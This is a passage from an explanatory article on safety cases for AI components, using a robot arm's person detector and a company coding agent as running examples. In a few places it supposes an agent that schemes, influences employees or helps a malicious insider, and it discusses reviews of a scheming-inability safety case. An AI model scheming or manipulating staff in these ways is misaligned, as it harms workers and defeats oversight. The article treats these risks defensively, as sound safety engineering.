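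| People are standing or walking | Tries crouching and lying dummies | A laser scanner near the floor stops the arm | New tasks for workers, or a new model version |
| Images arrive within 0.1 seconds | Overloads the network on purpose | The arm stops when an image is late | A new camera, network or serving software |
| The arm treats "unknown" as a person | Covers the lens | RobotCorp corrects the arm's software before anyone uses it | Any change to the detector's output or the arm's software |

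The last assumption follows advice from Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They recommend that a component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a guess. This only helps if the rest of the system responds safely when it does.

RobotCorp also has to check that the guarantee is good enough for its robot. A person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second, and the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. An image takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, the detector takes 0.2 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.5 seconds to stop the arm. Before the arm stops, the two get closer by:

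(1.6 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.83 metres

This is well under 3 metres. Suppose the supplier then releases a version that misses half as many people but takes one second to respond. The distance rises to 3.91 metres, and the arm hits the person at nearly full speed. The supplier could truthfully describe the new version as more accurate, but RobotCorp would have to reject it or slow the arm.

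The assumptions can matter more than the component's own accuracy. Suppose 2 per cent of approaches happen in light below the limit, where nobody has tested the detector. RobotCorp must then allow for the detector missing up to 2.1 per cent of all approaches, made up of the whole 2 per cent in poor light and up to 0.1 per cent in good light. A detector ten times as accurate would lower the figure only to 2.01 per cent, so RobotCorp could lower it more by buying lamps.

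The plan also reduces testing. Being 95 per cent confident that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people takes about 3,000 approaches without a miss, or 50 hours at one a minute. The supplier can run this test once for all its customers. RobotCorp can then check the assumptions and run 300 approaches on its own floor, which would very probably reveal a detector that misses 1 person in 100.

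### Guarantees that are only statistical

A supplier of bolts can guarantee that each one will hold a certain load, but the supplier of a neural network can usually offer only a failure rate, and the rate depends on where the network works. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on traffic photographs and counted how many of the people in them it found:

| Conditions | People in the photographs | Share found |
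|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The researchers trained this detector for the study, so its poor overall score of 65 per cent is weak evidence about commercial products. But that score doesn't show how the detector does in fog. Herd and colleagues propose a separate guarantee for each situation, with a stated uncertainty. For fog they estimate 25 per cent after allowing for the small sample, and they see the result mainly as a reason to test more in fog. The sample of 22 people is too small to pin down the rate, which could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 per cent by the usual statistical methods, but it is large enough to show that the detector does much worse in fog.

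This is harder for a general-purpose model, because requests to a chatbot don't fall into types as weather does. The best response is to make the system's safety depend less on the model. Zheng and colleagues describe a design in which a simpler controller that engineers have verified to be safe takes over when the learned one behaves unsafely. RobotCorp's physical limits serve a similar purpose, since a speed limit in hardware works equally well whether a person, a careless model or a scheming model wrote the code.

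The integrator still has to combine the components' failure rates into a claim about the whole system. If any one of three components could cause an accident, and each does so less than once in a million hours, the system has fewer than three such accidents in a million hours. This is true even if the components' failures are related.

Backups are trickier because, as with the toy's model and filter, multiplying their failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. In its safety case, RobotCorp tries to ensure independence by giving the agent no access to safety-critical settings.

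Recent research offers little beyond this arithmetic so far. Herd and colleagues think that a single statistical model of an entire system is usually infeasible. They suggest using one component's guarantee as evidence for the next one's assumptions, but they tried their method only on individual components and left combinations to future work. Zheng and colleagues also want to build system-level claims from contracts, test results and monitoring during use, but they list combining evidence as an open research problem. For now, an integrator may have to use numbers for some components and reasoned judgement for others, as Herd and colleagues say industry already does.

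### Assumptions too numerous to list

A page of assumptions might be enough for a detector's supplier, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee all of its users, who work in thousands of trades. This problem is older than such models. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of design methods, asks how much engineers need to know about a component's surroundings before they can write a safety contract for it.

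A developer can shorten the list by narrowing the claim. RobotCorp's team narrowed its scope from general use of Gemini throughout the company to a coding agent for product developers only. A developer could likewise write one case for a coding agent with stated permissions and another for a model that only summarises documents. Customers with other uses would at least know that no case covered those uses.

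The integrator can also start from the injuries it wants to prevent and work out what would have to go wrong to cause them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends using the safety case to explain how each side arrived at its assumptions. A reviewer can then ask whether the manufacturer has considered everything relevant about where the product will be used, and whether the supplier has considered how the manufacturer will integrate its component.

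RobotCorp's team compared its safety case with British government guidance on employees who harm their employers from within, and realised that it had overlooked some dangers involving people. For instance, the agent might influence employees or help a malicious one acquire new skills. No method can guarantee a complete list of dangers, which is another reason to have safeguards that work whatever the cause.

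### Why developers may not publish

According to Barrett and colleagues, developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide component safety cases. A developer has little to gain from going first. DeepMind published its argument, its tests, and some of its own doubts about the argument, and received a long list of criticisms that it would have avoided by publishing nothing. The reviewers praised DeepMind's openness and worried that their criticism might discourage others.

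*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends, much as Schnurr does, showing sensitive information only to trusted outsiders. It adds that the developer should say publicly that this evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument.

Customers could share reviews of safety cases, because each review takes a lot of work. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, for a single round with little help from the developer. If 200 customers each did the same, they would spend nearly 67 person-years on one model. They could instead rely on one thorough review and spend their own time on the assumptions that only they can check. Integrators can ask for such a review in their contracts.

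### Documents without understanding

A developer could publish a long safety case that nobody involved properly understands. Barrett and colleagues think this is more likely than it used to be, because firms work under time pressure and can have AI write documents that seem coherent. At RobotCorp, the agent might supply some of the evidence about itself, since it writes tests for its own code. In its draft, the team therefore counts what the agent writes as evidence only if somebody has independently confirmed it.

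The proposed remedy is a "personal understanding statement" from the manager who makes the decision. She has to explain the argument, give the reasons behind it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how she would revise it. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it. She may rely on experts for some parts if she says which parts and why she trusts those experts.

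The team designed tests for most of these abilities but did not run them, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish a manager who understands a case from one who has rehearsed it. The exercise may be useful, since team members who prepared their own statements found gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write.

In one of the proposed tests, an expert plants an error in the safety case and asks the manager to find it. For the robot arm, the expert could change the detector's response time from 0.2 seconds to 1 second and leave everything else unchanged. A manager who understood the case would refuse to let the arm run at full speed.
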